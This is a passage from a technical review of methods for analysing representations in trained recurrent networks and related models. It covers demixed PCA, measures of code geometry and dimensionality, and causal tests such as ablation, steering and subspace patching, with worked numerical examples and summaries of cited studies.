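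The order also changes the apparent strength of each signal. With choice first, 36% of the variance due to colour falls on the colour axis and 64% falls on the choice axis. With colour first, all of the variance due to colour falls on the colour axis, along with 64% of the variance due to choice.

In both orders, only the axis computed second isolates its variable. Projections onto (0, 1) do not vary with choice and projections onto (0.6, −0.8) do not vary with colour, whereas projections onto the axis computed first vary with both. The two axes that isolate a variable are not perpendicular, so no order can produce both.

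In one of the monkeys, the colour and choice coefficients were strongly correlated and the colour axis explained only a small fraction of the variance, so Mante and colleagues could neither accept nor reject the hypothesis that colour is filtered out early. Anyone applying the method to a controller should therefore report the cosines between the original regression vectors and repeat the analysis in another order.

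The denoising step also needs care in simulations. It has no benefit when the network has no noise, and it may discard low-variance directions that behaviour depends on.

One axis per variable may also not be enough. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, found that the code for context, decisions and sensory evidence had several dimensions and changed over time. Activity first moved along a line as evidence accumulated, then began to rotate.

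### Splitting the activity into parts

*Demixed principal component analysis* (dPCA) drops the requirement that axes be perpendicular. Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2016), in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, demonstrated it on 832 prefrontal neurons from monkeys that compared the frequencies of two vibrations presented three seconds apart. Six values of the first frequency and two decisions gave 12 conditions. One stimulus axis and one decision axis from targeted dimensionality reduction explained only 22% of the total variance. The first six ordinary principal components explained 69% but mixed stimulus, decision and time.

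The method first splits the activity $X$ by taking averages. For two variables $a$ and $b$ and time $t$,

$$X = X_t + X_{at} + X_{bt} + X_{abt} + X_{noise}.$$

- $X_t$ is the average over all conditions at each time step.
- $X_{at}$ is the average over the values of $b$, minus $X_t$. It holds everything that depends on $a$ alone, including effects of $a$ that change with time.
- $X_{bt}$ is the same for $b$.
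- $X_{abt}$ is what remains of each condition's average, which is the interaction.
- $X_{noise}$ is the difference between single trials and their condition's average.

For states of the form $h = a\,u + b\,v + ab\,m$ at a single moment, the middle three parts are $a\,u$, $b\,v$ and $ab\,m$.

For each part $X_\phi$, dPCA then finds a decoder matrix $D_\phi$, which compresses the full activity into a few components, and an encoder matrix $F_\phi$, which expands them again. Together they minimise

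$$\lVert X_\phi - F_\phi D_\phi X \rVert^2.$$

This problem has an exact solution. A least-squares regression predicts $X_\phi$ from $X$, and PCA on the predictions gives the encoder directions. Multiplying the regression matrix by the transposed encoder gives the decoder.

The choice and colour example shows why it helps to have separate encoder and decoder matrices. Let the state be $p\,(1, 0) + q\,(0.8, 0.6)$, where $p$ is the choice and $q$ the colour, each −1 or +1 and independent. The encoder for choice is (1, 0), the direction in which choice moves the state. The decoder for choice is (1, −1.33), which returns $p$ exactly and cancels $q$. It points the same way as (0.6, −0.8), the clean axis for choice. dPCA finds the decoder for colour separately, so it recovers both clean axes.

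Noise limits the separation. The decoder has a length of 1.67, so it amplifies noise by that factor. If each unit has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the best decoder shrinks to about (0.66, −0.52), and its average output is $0.66p + 0.22q$. The choice component now responds to colour a third as strongly as it does to choice. *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas* (2014), which presents an early version of the method, acknowledges that linear separation of a population is not guaranteed in advance. In the recordings it analysed, however, nearly perpendicular readouts could extract all the measured variables. Most of the activity in those recordings depended only on time.

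In a noiseless network, separation may instead be too easy. If the population states are linearly independent, a linear map can reproduce any part exactly, just as a linear decoder can fit any labelling of states in general position, so perfect separation reveals little. The sizes of the parts are still informative because they come from averages the analyst computes before fitting anything.

The size of the interaction part measures conjunctive coding in the whole population. At one moment, its share of the variance between conditions is

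$$\frac{\lVert X_{ab}\rVert^2}{\lVert X_a\rVert^2 + \lVert X_b\rVert^2 + \lVert X_{ab}\rVert^2}.$$

The population's interaction share is the average of the single units' interaction shares, weighted by each unit's variance, so a nearly silent unit hardly counts. Rotating the population states doesn't change it, so it suits unconstrained networks better than a count of conjunctive units, which can change completely under a rotation.

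Noise inflates this measure too, and more so when variables have many values. With six stimuli and two decisions, the stimulus part has five degrees of freedom, the decision part one and the interaction part five. Noise alone would therefore put 5/11, or 45%, of the variance into the interaction. One remedy is to estimate each part separately from two halves of the trials and multiply the two estimates entry by entry, because noise that is independent between the halves averages out. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* plots an interaction component for the monkey recordings alongside those for stimulus and decision, but plotting a component does not show that the interaction is large.

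The averages also need every combination of values to occur. All combinations occur in the vibration task because the second vibration varies and the first alone does not determine the decision. If the cue and the stimuli fully determine a controller's action, the simplest solution is to leave the action out of the analysis.

### Four measures of geometry

The split into parts needs a list of task variables. The *participation ratio* needs only the variances $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \ldots$ of the principal components:

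$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}.$$

The participation ratio is $D$ if the activity varies equally in $D$ directions and not at all in the others. Unequal variances lower it. For example, the code $(3a, b)$ has variances of 9 and 1 and a participation ratio of 1.22, although a linear readout can recover both variables.

The other three measures come from *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex* (2020) by Bernardi, Benna and colleagues. They test how well linear readouts can separate the conditions and whether those readouts also work on new conditions.

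*Shattering dimensionality* is the average accuracy of linear decoders over all ways to split the conditions into two equal groups. Four conditions allow three such splits, which correspond to $a$, $b$ and their exclusive-or, and eight conditions allow 35. Unlike Rigotti's count of possible classifications, this average changes smoothly with noise.

*Cross-condition generalisation performance* is the score from the decoding test that leaves out whole conditions, averaged over different choices of held-out conditions. A high value means that a direction that decodes the variable also works for new combinations of variable values. Bernardi and colleagues call this an abstract format.

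The *parallelism score* compares directions without training a decoder. For variable $a$, it is the average cosine between the vectors from the state at $a = -1$ to the state at $a = +1$, with one vector for each setting of the other variables. For an arbitrary split with no natural pairs, the score uses the pairing with the highest average cosine.

To see how the measures trade off, take the code $(a, b, g\,ab)$, where $g$ is the strength of the interaction. The variances along the three axes are 1, 1 and $g^2$, so

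$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{(2+g^2)^2}{2+g^4}.$$

The vector for $a$ is $(2, 0, 2g)$ when $b = +1$ and $(2, 0, -2g)$ when $b = -1$. The cosine between them, which is the parallelism score for $a$, is

$$\frac{1-g^2}{1+g^2}.$$

The two accuracies in the table hold when each unit has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the decoder is optimal for that noise.

| Interaction strength g | Interaction share | Participation ratio | Shattering dimensionality | Parallelism for a | Generalisation of a to the other value of b |
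|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 88% | 1 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 2.45 | 93% | 0.6 | 91% |
| 1 | 0.33 | 3 | 98% | 0 | 50% |

Conjunctive coding makes more classifications possible but makes directions less parallel. Raising $g$ from 0 to 0.5 increases exclusive-or accuracy from 70% to 84%, while generalisation accuracy falls only from 98% to 91%. Without noise, both accuracies are 100% at $g = 0.5$. A network can therefore be both conjunctive and abstract, and finding one property is not evidence against the other.

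Parallelism does not guarantee generalisation. The two-unit code with responses $a + 0.3b$ and $0.6b + 0.5ab$ has a parallelism score of 0.6 for $a$, yet its decoder for $a$ generalises from $b = -1$ to $b = +1$ but not the other way. The score depends only on the directions of the vectors, not on where they start.

Noise raises the measured participation ratio, and a small sample lowers it. If every unit in a large population has independent noise of equal variance, the ratio rises by a factor of about $(1 + r)^2$, where $r$ is the total noise variance divided by the total signal variance. With as much noise as signal, a two-dimensional code appears to have eight dimensions. Averaging over $n$ trials divides $r$ by $n$. Small samples lower the estimate because $P$ states can span at most $P - 1$ dimensions around their mean. If 256 units carry only independent noise of equal variance, the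 true ratio is 256, but 24 recorded states would give about 21.

### What training does to the geometry

The outputs a network must produce partly determine which of these geometries it learns. With two binary variables, a linear output layer needs the interaction only when it has to report their exclusive-or. Johnston and Fusi extended this reasoning to larger sets of tasks in 2023 and found that feedforward networks developed abstract codes when they had to learn many classifications of the same underlying variables. Those networks had no recurrent connections, so their results do not show how a controller's code changes during a trial.

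Piwek, Stokes and Summerfield (2023), in *A recurrent neural network model of prefrontal brain activity*, followed such a change in 30 recurrent networks of 200 rectified units. Each trial began with two colours at different locations. After a delay of seven time steps, a *retrospective cue* indicated one of the locations, and after a second delay the network had to report the colour shown there. The networks had noisy hidden units, and their average error was 16.4 degrees on the colour wheel.

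At the end of each delay, the states for the colours at one location formed a ring that lay mostly in a plane. Piwek and colleagues reduced the activity to three dimensions and measured the angle between the planes for the two locations. They also computed an *alignment index*, the share (from 0 to 1) of one location's variance that the other location's subspace captures.

Before the cue, the planes were close to perpendicular, and the alignment index for two-dimensional subspaces averaged 0.26. After the cue, the planes for the cued colours were almost parallel, with an average angle of 5.7 degrees and an index of 0.63. The rings also lined up, so that each colour occupied the same position on both. In a direct test of cross-condition generalisation, linear classifiers trained to tell colours apart when one location was cued also worked when the other was cued. One plane moved much more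 than the other, which roughly kept its original orientation.

Whether the code before the cue counts as conjunctive depends on the choice of variables. If the variables are the colour at the first location and the colour at the second, each has its own plane and the code is additive. If they are the cued colour and the cued location, the direction that encodes each colour changes with location, which is a strong interaction. The cue removes most of this interaction, so the code for the cued colour then depends much less on its location.

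The two measures of orientation can disagree, so both are worth reporting. Any two planes through the same point in three dimensions share at least a line. If they meet at a right angle, half the variance of an evenly spread ring in one plane also lies in the other, so the alignment index should be about 0.5. The observed index was 0.26, so the planes were more separate than a three-dimensional plot can show. In a second set of networks, trained with delays of varying length, the planes after the cue differed by 2.7 degrees on average, but the alignment index for two-dimensional subspaces was 0.13, up from 0.09 before the cue. The three-dimensional plot, where the planes look parallel, therefore captures only a small part of these networks' geometry.

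The networks could solve the task without the rotation. Piwek and colleagues varied the length of the second delay and found that the alignment rose after the cue only when the delay was at least three steps long. With shorter delays, networks answered directly from the nearly perpendicular planes. Piwek and colleagues suggest that the parallel arrangement makes memories more robust. This is plausible, but they kept the total trial length constant, so a longer second delay always came with a shorter first one, and either change could have contributed to the rise in alignment.

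Before training, the networks had perpendicular planes in both delays because their inputs were perpendicular. Halfway through learning, when the error had stalled at about half its initial value, the planes were parallel in both delays. If both colours occupy the same plane in the same way, the state contains little more than their sum, and the network cannot use a later cue to pick one out, which would explain the stall. The networks then learned to keep the colours apart until the cue arrived.

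Decoding accuracy alone would hide how differently the networks represented cued and uncued colours. After the cue, linear decoders could still tell pairs of uncued colours apart with 98% accuracy, even though the polygon formed by the uncued colours had only about 1/28 of the area of the one for the cued colours. The uncued planes also did not have a consistent orientation across networks.

### Intrinsic and embedding dimension

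One angle is enough to specify any point on a ring, so the ring's *intrinsic dimension* is 1. Its *embedding dimension* is the number of directions it occupies in the surrounding space, which is two for a flat ring and more for a twisted one. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, apply both terms to neural activity. They propose that the intrinsic dimension reflects which variables the activity encodes, while the embedding dimension reflects how the network processes them.

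Conjunctive coding changes the embedding dimension of the code but not its intrinsic dimension. If $a$ and $b$ vary continuously, the code $(a, b, g\,ab)$ forms a flat surface when $g = 0$ and a saddle otherwise. Two coordinates describe either surface, so the intrinsic dimension is 2, but the saddle spans three directions, so its embedding dimension is 3. An embedding dimension above the intrinsic dimension does not prove conjunctive coding, because activity that encodes a single variable can also curve. For example, the code $(a, a^2)$ has an intrinsic dimension of 1 and an embedding dimension of 2.

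Additive mixing need not raise either dimension. In *Low-Dimensional Manifolds Support Multiplexed Integrations in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Fanthomme and Monasson (2020) trained networks to keep $D$ running totals of separate input signals, with each total fading over time. The hidden state stayed close to a $D$-dimensional surface whose shape depended on the activation function, and each unit carried information about every total to some degree. In the simplest case, with one total, linear units and recurrent weights that started at zero, the learned weight matrix had rank 1, so the state moved along a single line and each unit scaled the total by its own factor.

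The two dimensions require different estimation methods. The participation ratio and *parallel analysis* use principal components, so they measure the embedding dimension. Parallel analysis shuffles each unit's activity separately to destroy the correlations between units, then counts the original components whose variance exceeds nearly all of the values obtained from the shuffled data.

Methods for the intrinsic dimension look at distances between nearby points instead. On a surface, doubling the radius around a point multiplies the number of neighbours by about four, and in a solid volume by eight. In general, the number grows as $r^D$. The *two-nearest-neighbour* estimator uses only the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each point to its two closest neighbours. If the points are locally spread evenly over a $D$-dimensional surface, then

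$$P\!\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1} > x\right) = x^{-D},$$

so the observed ratios reveal $D$.

These local methods have two weaknesses. Noise scatters the points in all directions, so at distances smaller than the noise, even a curve looks high-dimensional. The number of points needed also grows exponentially with the dimension. In ten dimensions, for example, halving the radius leaves about one neighbour in a thousand. With too few points, the methods underestimate high dimensions.

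*Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* (Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues, 2026) starts from a method that estimates dimension by fitting the whole distribution of distances between points. The method needs far fewer points, but it assumes they form a flat cloud that looks the same in every direction. For a sheet rolled up in three dimensions, it estimated a dimension of 2.73 instead of 2. The paper's local version applies the method to many small neighbourhoods and discards those that fit badly or whose centre of mass lies far from any data point, which is a sign of curvature. It then takes the most common remaining estimate, which was 2.04 for the rolled sheet.

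They compared the estimators on trained networks and on synthetic data of known dimension. In the "React-Go" task, a network must respond in the direction of a stimulus as soon as it appears. The response direction and the time within the trial should be enough to describe the network's activity, so the expected dimension is 2.

| Estimator | React-Go network, expected 2 | Flat data, true value 40 | Nonlinear data, true value 10 | Nonlinear data, true value 40 |
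|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel analysis | 7 | 29.3 | 23.7 | 29.3 |
| Maximum likelihood, from several neighbours | 3.3 | 5.7 | 8.7 | 13.2 |
| Two nearest neighbours | 7.0 | 6.5 | 8.7 | 13.2 |
| Local method of Fadanni and colleagues | 2.35 | 29.3 | 9.3 | 17.4 |

The two values of 7 for the network have different causes. The network's activity formed a cone that bent through several directions, and parallel analysis counted them all. The two-nearest-neighbour estimate was high because of small-scale noise, and it fell to 2.05 when Fadanni and colleagues thinned out the data, which increased the distances between neighbours.

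In the synthetic data with 40 dimensions, the neighbour methods gave estimates that were far too low. Even the local method missed many dimensions in the flat data because some of them had very little variance. It did worse on the nonlinear data, where the density of points varied sharply. The ranges reported with the estimates span the 10th to 90th percentile of the local estimates, so they don't measure uncertainty about the true dimension. For the React-Go network, this range was 2.09 to 3.89, which excludes the expected value of 2.

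The main experiment trained ten separate networks for each of the 20 tasks that Yang and colleagues had designed. Each network had 256 softplus units and some noise, and the analysis used its activity over 200 trials. For tasks that require a response towards or away from one stimulus, the local method gave values between 2.2 and 2.6. For decisions between two stimuli, the values were mostly 2 to 3 when the stimuli were simultaneous and mostly 3.5 to 4 when a delay separated them. Fadanni and colleagues attribute the increase to the network having to remember the first stimulus and to its activity returning to rest along a different path.

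Parallel analysis gave values from 3 to 15, which often differed between networks trained on the same task. The participation ratio ranged from 1 to 5 and did not correlate with the local estimates for the decision tasks. It could fall close to 1 in the React-Go task because a single component, which tracked time within the trial, dominated the variance. A low participation ratio may therefore reflect the shared time course more than the code for the stimulus.

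These results support the idea that the task constrains the intrinsic dimension more tightly than the embedding dimension, at least among networks with the same architecture and activation function. They are less informative about rules, because a cue with two values adds no continuous coordinate. The cue may only place a second copy of the same surface elsewhere in the space, and a local estimate of dimension is the same on both copies. Finding the rule, or its combination with the stimulus, still requires axes, decoders or a comparison of directions between conditions.

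## Testing whether the network uses a decoded variable

Decoders, axes and measures of geometry cannot show that a network's actions depend on a variable. To test that, an experimenter changes the network's state while it runs and compares the resulting behaviour with a prediction. A simulation allows any such change at any moment. Interpreting the outcome is harder, because behaviour can stay the same even if the network uses the variable, and can change even if the network doesn't use it.

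### A ladder of evidence

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, define three claims of increasing strength:

- *Weak decodability*: a linear decoder predicts the variable on new data of the same kind as its training data.
- *Strong decodability*: the same decoder, without retraining, stays accurate after a controlled change to the input that alters the variable.
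- *Steerability*: moving the state along the decoder's direction makes the network act as it would if the variable had really changed.

Their example is a robot told to "pick up the red mug", and the decoded variable is the height of the named object. If the mug was the only target in the training data, a decoder can score perfectly by always outputting the mug's height. This error shows up when the instruction changes to "pick up the blue bowl". To test steering, the experimenter shifts the network's state until the decoder outputs a greater height, then checks whether the arm reaches higher.

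Bhardwaj and colleagues tested π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It has a stack of layers and no recurrent hidden layer, but the definitions also suit a recurrent network if time steps replace layers. A linear decoder at the first layer explained 95% of the variance in the fraction of the task remaining. However, its output hardly changed when the instruction named an apple instead of a pear, although the robot had made no progress with the apple. A decoder at a later layer responded to the instruction once its training data included swapped instructions, but it explained only 33% of the variance. This decoder does not meet the definition of strong decodability, because it was trained on the kind of change it was supposed to generalise to.

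Bhardwaj and colleagues tried without success to steer the model by shifting its first-layer state by an amount corresponding to 20% more progress. Decoders at the 17 later layers did not detect the shift, and the robot's actions did not become more like those from later in the task. However, the direction of the shift came from the decoder that had not responded to the instruction, and the test covered only five demonstrations. The result is better evidence about that direction than about whether the model uses progress at all.

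### The interventions step by step

Silencing a group of units means holding their activity at a fixed value while the rest of the network runs. The choice of value affects the result. Suppose a unit has an activity of 5.1 when $a = +1$ and 4.9 when $a = -1$. Setting it to zero removes a constant input of about 5 from every unit it drives, which may disrupt the network far more than losing the small signal about $a$. Setting it to its average of 5 removes only the signal.

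To remove a direction instead, let $\hat w$ be the decoder's weight vector scaled to length 1, and let $\bar h$ be the average state. At each chosen step, the experimenter makes the replacement

$$h \leftarrow h - \bigl[\hat w\cdot(h - \bar h)\bigr]\,\hat w$$

and lets the network continue. The old decoder now gives the same output on every trial. A new decoder may still find the variable along another direction, so the experimenter should train one on the altered states and repeat the removal until no decoder succeeds.

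Steering adds to the state instead of removing something from it. To change the decoder's output by $\Delta$, the experimenter uses

$$h \leftarrow h + \frac{\Delta}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

The direction $w$ is right for reading a variable but often wrong for changing it, because moving the state along $w$ can change other variables too. In the earlier example, choice $p$ and colour $q$, each −1 or +1, give the state $p\,(1, 0) + q\,(0.8, 0.6)$, and the decoder for choice is (1, −1.33). Changing the decoded choice from −1 to +1 along this direction adds (0.72, −0.96) to the state, which also lowers the colour by 1.6, from +1 to −0.6 for example. Adding (2, 0), the direction in which choice itself moves the state, changes only the choice. When steering along a decoder's weights fails, the direction between the average states for the variable's two values is worth trying.

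Swapping, also known as patching, takes the new values from another trial. If the columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span a subspace, then

$$h_B \leftarrow h_B + VV^{T}(h_A - h_B)$$

gives trial $B$ the values that trial $A$ had in that subspace and leaves everything else in place. If $V$ includes every direction, trial $B$ continues from the complete state of trial $A$. In a standard recurrent network without noise, the past acts only through this state, so with the same later inputs trial $B$ must end exactly as trial $A$ would. A complete swap cannot fail, and only a partial one can show where in the state a variable lies.

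### What would show that the network uses a combination

For conjunctive coding, the prediction has to distinguish the combination from its parts, which the context-dependent rule makes possible. With stimuli $s_1$ and $s_2$ and cue $k$, the correct action is $\tfrac{1}{2}(s_1 + s_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}k(s_1 - s_2)$. The additive term alone determines the action when the stimuli agree, and the product term alone determines it when they conflict, because the other term is zero in each case.

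Suppose the hidden state carries $s_1$, $s_2$, $k$, $ks_1$ and $ks_2$ along separate directions, and the output layer computes the action from them. Removing directions just before the response should then have the following effects:

| Directions removed | Stimuli agree | Stimuli conflict |
|---|---|---|
| None | Correct | Correct |
| The products $ks_1$ and $ks_2$ | Correct | Chance |
| The stimuli $s_1$ and $s_2$ | Chance | Correct |
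| The cue $k$ | Correct | Correct |

The two failures form a double dissociation between two kinds of trial within one task. The failure that occurs only when the stimuli agree is more informative, because those trials are easier.

Steering can also show when the network combines $a$ and $b$. Suppose the correct action is the exclusive-or of the two. Before the network has computed the product $ab$, moving the state along the direction for $a$ should push the action one way if $b = +1$ and the other way if $b = -1$. Once the network has computed the product and the output layer depends only on it, moving along $a$ should not affect the action, while moving along $ab$ should push the action the same way in all four conditions.

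Near the response, the direction for $ab$ may encode only the action, so steering along it proves little. A better task adds one of two cues late in the trial to set which button means "different". The direction for $ab$ should then determine the judgement before the cue appears, and pushing the state along that direction should lead to opposite button presses under the two cues.

### Controls

Researchers usually compare removing a decoder's directions with removing the same number of random directions. Like the comparison with random subspaces that Saha and colleagues used, this one can be too lenient because random directions contain little of the variance. A fairer control uses random directions that displace the state as far as the tested direction does.

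Removing random directions can also do more damage than removing the decoded ones. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. Transformers have no recurrent state and retrieve earlier inputs through learned links called attention. Decoders could recover how deeply each bracket was nested and how far apart brackets were in the nesting structure. Removing a few directions for distance had almost no effect on accuracy, while removing equally many random ones reduced it substantially. Blocking the attention link from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, while blocking a random link lowered it by 0.014. However, further interventions showed that the directions for depth and distance help to compute the link between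 partners. So if removing a variable's directions has no effect, that doesn't prove the network doesn't use the variable.

The experimenter should also measure what else changes. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that judged statements true or false. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites a state as a sum of many learned features, only a few of which are active at once. They ranked the features by alignment with a decoder for truth, and separately by how strongly the model's answer depended on them. Across five resamples, removing features near the top of both rankings changed 10.5% of the answers. Removing the same number of features chosen from the decoder's ranking alone changed 5.9%, and removing random features changed 1.0%.

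Tiwari and colleagues added two measurements that would suit any controller. They tracked the decoder's output separately from the answer, and found that the features taken from the decoder's ranking alone changed that output most. They also checked that every answer was still "true" or "false", so the changed answers did not come from a general breakdown. For a controller that moves an agent, the equivalent check is whether the agent still moves normally when it heads for a different goal.

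Recurrent networks need one more control, because the network may restore a variable after the experimenter removes it. The variable may still be present in the input, or another direction may carry it and feed it back. The experimenter can detect this by decoding the variable again at each later step, or by comparing the effect of removing it at one step with the effect of removing it at every step.

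### Decodable directions in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, combined decoders with most of these interventions. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model is a recurrent network with 27 million parameters that solves grid puzzles. Over 16 rounds, it updates a high-level hidden state and a low-level one that changes more often. Its output is a completed grid, so it is not strictly a controller, but a controller with two interacting hidden states would raise the same questions.

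Linear decoders predicted with about 88% accuracy whether a digit in a Sudoku broke a rule in its row, column or box. Rodrigues and Kang then removed the decoders' directions from the network's state. This changed performance on Sudoku and mazes only a little, about as much as removing random directions did. They conclude that these directions have no special role in the computation.

That conclusion holds for the individual directions, but not for the variables. Decoders trained from different random seeds found different directions. For Sudoku, two decoders for the same variable had an average cosine of about 0.71. For several properties of maze cells, such as being a dead end or lying near the goal, the cosine was below 0.2, although the decoders were 78% to 85% accurate. If two decoders have perpendicular directions, removing one direction doesn't change the other decoder's output. The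 removal therefore cannot have erased these variables, and the network may still have used them.

Some of the variables may also have been less decodable than they seemed. By the last round, the network filled in about 82% of Sudoku cells correctly, so a decoder that labelled every cell "correct" would be right about 82% of the time. The trained decoders for correctness were only slightly better, at 82.5% and 83.3%. In mazes, about 92% of the network's paths were valid, and the decoders for validity reached 95.7% from the high-level state and 92.1% from the low-level state.

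Interventions on whole states had much larger effects. Setting either the high-level or the low-level state to zero in every round lowered accuracy on Sudoku cells by 19.3 percentage points. Zeroing the high-level state in only the first round lowered accuracy by 6.8 points, and doing so in only the last round lowered it by 26.0. Zeroing the low-level state in any single reported round lowered accuracy by less than 1 point. The network can evidently rebuild its low-level state from the input and the high-level state, so a test at a single step would wrongly suggest that the low-level state is irrelevant.

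In the maze task, the result depended heavily on the choice of intervention. Zeroing the low-level state in one round never reduced the share of valid paths by more than 4.5 percentage points. Replacing it with the low-level state from another maze reduced the share by 43 to 56 percentage points from step 4 onwards. The network can rebuild a zeroed state, but it apparently continues from a plausible state even when that state belongs to the wrong maze.

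Rodrigues and Kang also used a sparse autoencoder to look for important features. On Sudoku, removing the 50 most active of its 2,048 features reduced performance by 3.63 points, and removing 50 random ones reduced it by about 3.4. In a network trained with fuller gradients, the drops were 29.64 and 29.63 points. They take this as evidence that the computation is spread across the whole state.

A simpler explanation is that most of the damage came from the autoencoder. Whichever features it removes, the procedure replaces the state with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction and compares the result with the untouched network. In the Sudoku dictionary that Rodrigues and Kang examined, only 249 of the 2,048 features were active at least 0.1% of the time. Fifty features chosen at random would include about six of these, so removing them should do less harm than removing the 50 most active.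 Running the network on the reconstruction with no features removed would distinguish between the two explanations.

### Silencing units by function

In *Linear and categorical coding units in the mouse gustatory cortex*, Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that silencing some groups of units impaired a model network, while silencing a larger group did not. They modelled mice that tasted mixtures of sugar and salt, waited, and then licked left or right depending on which taste dominated. For each of 23 recording sessions, they trained a recurrent network to make the correct choices. They also trained about 17% of its units to reproduce the activity of recorded neurons, and gave the rest no target activity.

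Lang and colleagues classified the 3,681 units by how their activity varied with the mixture in short time windows. The activity of *linear* units followed the concentration. The activity of *step-perception* units switched between mixtures that were mostly sugar and those that were mostly salt, and that of *step-choice* units switched with the direction of the lick. Error trials distinguished perception from choice because the lick did not match the mixture. Each label applied to about a quarter of the units at some point in the trial, while 56.8% of the units never received a label.

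Lang and colleagues found that silencing all the units with any one label for the whole trial reduced accuracy, but silencing the unlabelled majority had no significant effect. The labelled groups also contributed at different times. Silencing linear units during the first 1.2 seconds after the taste reduced accuracy, as did silencing either kind of step unit during the last 1.2 seconds before the decision. The whole-trial results held even when they silenced only units whose activity had not been constrained during training.

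These results do not establish separate roles for the three types, because the groups overlap. The shares of units with each label add up to 76.5%, but only 43.2% of units have a label, so the average labelled unit has about 1.8 labels. Silencing the linear units therefore silences many step units too. The comparison with unlabelled units also needs care, because only 9.4% of them responded differently to different mixtures, so silencing them could remove little information. Comparing groups with equal amounts of variation across mixtures would test whether the *form* of a unit's response matters. The labels also do not address conjunctive coding, since each describes a response to the mixture or the choice, not to a combination of the two.

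### Removing parts of the weights

An experimenter can also intervene on the connections. In *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022) asked how much of a trained weight matrix a network needs. They trained networks of 100 tanh units without constraining the weights or activity. In the main task, the context determined which of two noisy inputs a network had to add up over time.

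Krause and colleagues split the recurrent weight matrix $W$ into 100 components by singular value decomposition, which orders them by how much of the variance in the weights they explain. They then rebuilt the matrix from the largest components. One example network needed 88 of them to recover its original performance, which they defined as an error at most four times that of the full network. Adding a single component could suddenly make performance worse. In one case, going from 60 to 61 components slightly changed the activity near the start of the trial, which was enough to send it towards the wrong choice.

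This led them to rank directions by their effect on the activity instead. Let $r$ be the vector of unit activities at some moment. For a direction $a$ of length 1, they replaced $W$ with $W - aa^{T}W$, so that the recurrent input could no longer move the state along $a$. Over one time step $dt$, this changes the next state by

$$\Delta f = \frac{dt}{\tau}\,\lvert a\cdot Wr\rvert.$$

They found the directions with the largest $\Delta f$ at more than 100 states along the network's average trajectories and combined them into a single ranking of *operative dimensions*. These are column dimensions, the directions that the weights write to. A similar procedure ranks the row dimensions, the directions of activity that the weights read. On average over 20 networks, either 15 column dimensions or 27 row dimensions were enough for the original performance.

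The formula explains the gap between 15 and 88. At each state, $\Delta f$ is largest when $a$ points along the recurrent input $Wr$, and it is zero for every perpendicular direction. Combining many states therefore amounts to finding the principal components of the recurrent input during the task, without subtracting its mean. The 15 dimensions describe the recurrent input the weights produce during the task, while the 88 components reflect the input the matrix could produce from any activity. Fewer than ten dimensions contained over 95% of the variance in the networks' activity, which makes the small number of operative dimensions less surprising. The result still goes beyond a description of activity, because the networks performed the task with the reduced weights.

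Operative dimensions are properties of the weight matrix, and the method does not identify which task variable each one serves. Krause and colleagues partly linked the dimensions to task variables by sampling states from one context at a time. Weights rebuilt from one context's dimensions worked poorly in the other context, whereas weights rebuilt from trials with one choice worked fairly well for the other choice. The networks therefore used largely different parts of the weight matrix to select and add up evidence in the two contexts.

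The method's results depend on which states are sampled. Random states gave much worse results, and a part of the matrix that seems unnecessary along average trajectories may matter in other states. The rest of the matrix may not be useless either, since a later paper, *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026), argues that high-rank connections help with both precision and generalisation.

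### States that the network never visits

Steering and swapping, like ablation, can put a network in a state that it would never reach on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) compared natural states with those produced by three common methods: moving the state along the difference between two averages, editing it through a sparse autoencoder, and swapping a learned subspace. The comparison used the earth mover's distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. For all three methods, the distance between altered and natural states was greater than the distance between two sets of natural states. This happened even with methods that change behaviour as intended, so successful steering does not show that the altered states are realistic.

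Conjunctive codes make the problem hard to avoid. In the code $(a, b, ab)$, the third activity always equals the product of the other two. Changing the sign of any one unit breaks this rule and produces a state that belongs to none of the four conditions. Turning a natural state for $a = -1$ into the natural state for $a = +1$ with the same $b$ requires adding $(2, 0, 2b)$, so no fixed change works for both values of $b$. Swapping the first unit alone can still show what reads that unit, but it does not simulate a trial with a different $a$.

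### The dispute over subspace swaps

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a swap can produce exactly the predicted change in behaviour by opening a pathway that the network does not normally use. For a swap to work, activity along the swapped direction must differ between the two trials, and changing that activity must be able to affect the output. A direction can meet these conditions by combining two unrelated components: one that varies between trials but has no effect on the output, and one that could affect the output but normally stays constant.

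A network with three hidden units is enough to show this. For an input $x$, the hidden state is $(x, 0, x)$. The output is $2h_2 + h_3$, so it equals $x$ and ignores $h_1$. Take a trial with $x = 1$ and swap in one direction from a trial with $x = 5$:

| Direction of the swap | State afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 0, 1)/√2 | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

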